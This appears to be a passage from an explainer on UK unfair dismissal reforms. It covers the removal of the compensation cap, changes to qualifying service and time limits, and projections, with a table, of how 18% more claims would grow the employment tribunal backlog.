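A chatbot could easily get these changes wrong. If it relies on training data from before the changes, it may tell a worker with a year's service that she cannot claim. If its information includes the six-month time limit but not the date the limit takes effect, it may give someone dismissed on 30 September a deadline at the end of March instead of in December.

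The cap limits compensation for an unfairly dismissed worker's losses to a year's pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. The warehouse worker earns £24,000 a year, so that is the most she could get for lost earnings, even if she were out of work for two years. Someone in her position dismissed in January 2027 could claim the full £48,000, though she would have to show that she had tried to find another job. Most people find work within two years, so the change matters most to high earners and to people kept out of work by illness or age.

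Removing the cap on compensation may also affect settlements. An employer can now answer a chatbot's £30,000 estimate of the warehouse worker's losses by pointing out that the law caps her compensation at £24,000. From January the employer will no longer be able to say this, and the two sides will have to argue about how long she would have been unemployed.

The changes could make some claims simpler, because the old rules encouraged complicated ones. Discrimination and whistleblowing claims need no minimum service and have no cap on compensation, so a worker with short service or a high salary has had good reason to bring one. Miss Wright, the secretary in the mouldy cheese case, had worked for her employer for about a year. Under the new law she could have argued that her employer had no fair reason to dismiss her, and the tribunal would not have had to decide whether a complaint about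 cheese was whistleblowing. An unfair dismissal claim like that would normally go to the standard track and need a day or two.

Some workers will still have less than six months' service, like the bar worker who applied for interim relief after seven weeks. Others may bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim and add a whistleblowing claim, since a chatbot makes that easy. Interim relief would also remain a reason to allege whistleblowing.

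### What 18% more claims would do to the backlog

The government estimates the Act will bring the tribunals 18% more claims, close to the 17% that Osborne Clarke reported for Acas and the tribunals together. The table applies the 18% to the tribunals' recent workload and assumes they finish no more claims than they do now. The second column multiplies the figures for April to June 2026 by four.

| | At the pace of 2025/26 | At the pace of April–June 2026 |
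|---|---|---|
| Single claims received a year | 50,000 | 56,000 |
| With 18% more | 59,000 | 66,000 |
| Disposed of a year | 26,000 | 24,400 |
| Growth in the backlog without the Act | 24,000 | 31,600 |
| Growth in the backlog with the Act | 33,000 | 41,700 |

On the 2025/26 figures, the Act would add 9,000 claims a year, so the backlog would grow by 33,000 a year instead of 24,000. With 70,000 single claims already open in June 2026, the backlog would pass 100,000 during 2027 with or without the Act. The same is true at the more recent pace, because claims were already arriving more than twice as fast as the tribunals finished them.

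Some of the extra claimants will settle or withdraw, so the assumption that disposals will not rise at all is too pessimistic. If the tribunals finished 52 of every 100 extra claims, the overall rate in 2025/26, the Act would add about 4,300 a year to the backlog. At the 2024/25 rate of 82, it would add about 1,600. Ordinary unfair dismissal claims are shorter than the average open-track case, which makes a smaller increase more plausible.

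The 18% is less certain than the calculation. If officials started from a normal year before the recent surge, such as 2024/25 with its 36,000 claims, they were expecting about 6,500 extra claims rather than 9,000. They may also have assumed that newly protected workers would claim as often as other workers had in the past. In that case, chatbots could push the number higher by making more people aware of the right and drafting their claim forms.

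Finishing all 9,000 extra claims would take about 12,000 more sitting days a year at the present rate, or the work of 60 full-time judges. That is more judges than the tribunals sought in the recruitment competition they opened in March, and the 2026/27 allocation allows for about 800 extra days.

Many of the new claims will not appear in the statistics until the spring or summer of 2027, because a worker dismissed on 1 January has until the end of June to file, and longer if conciliation pauses the time limit. The longer time limit could also make receipts dip in early 2027, as people dismissed after 1 October take extra months to file. A fall in that quarter would therefore be weak evidence that demand had eased or that workers had stopped using chatbots to make claims.
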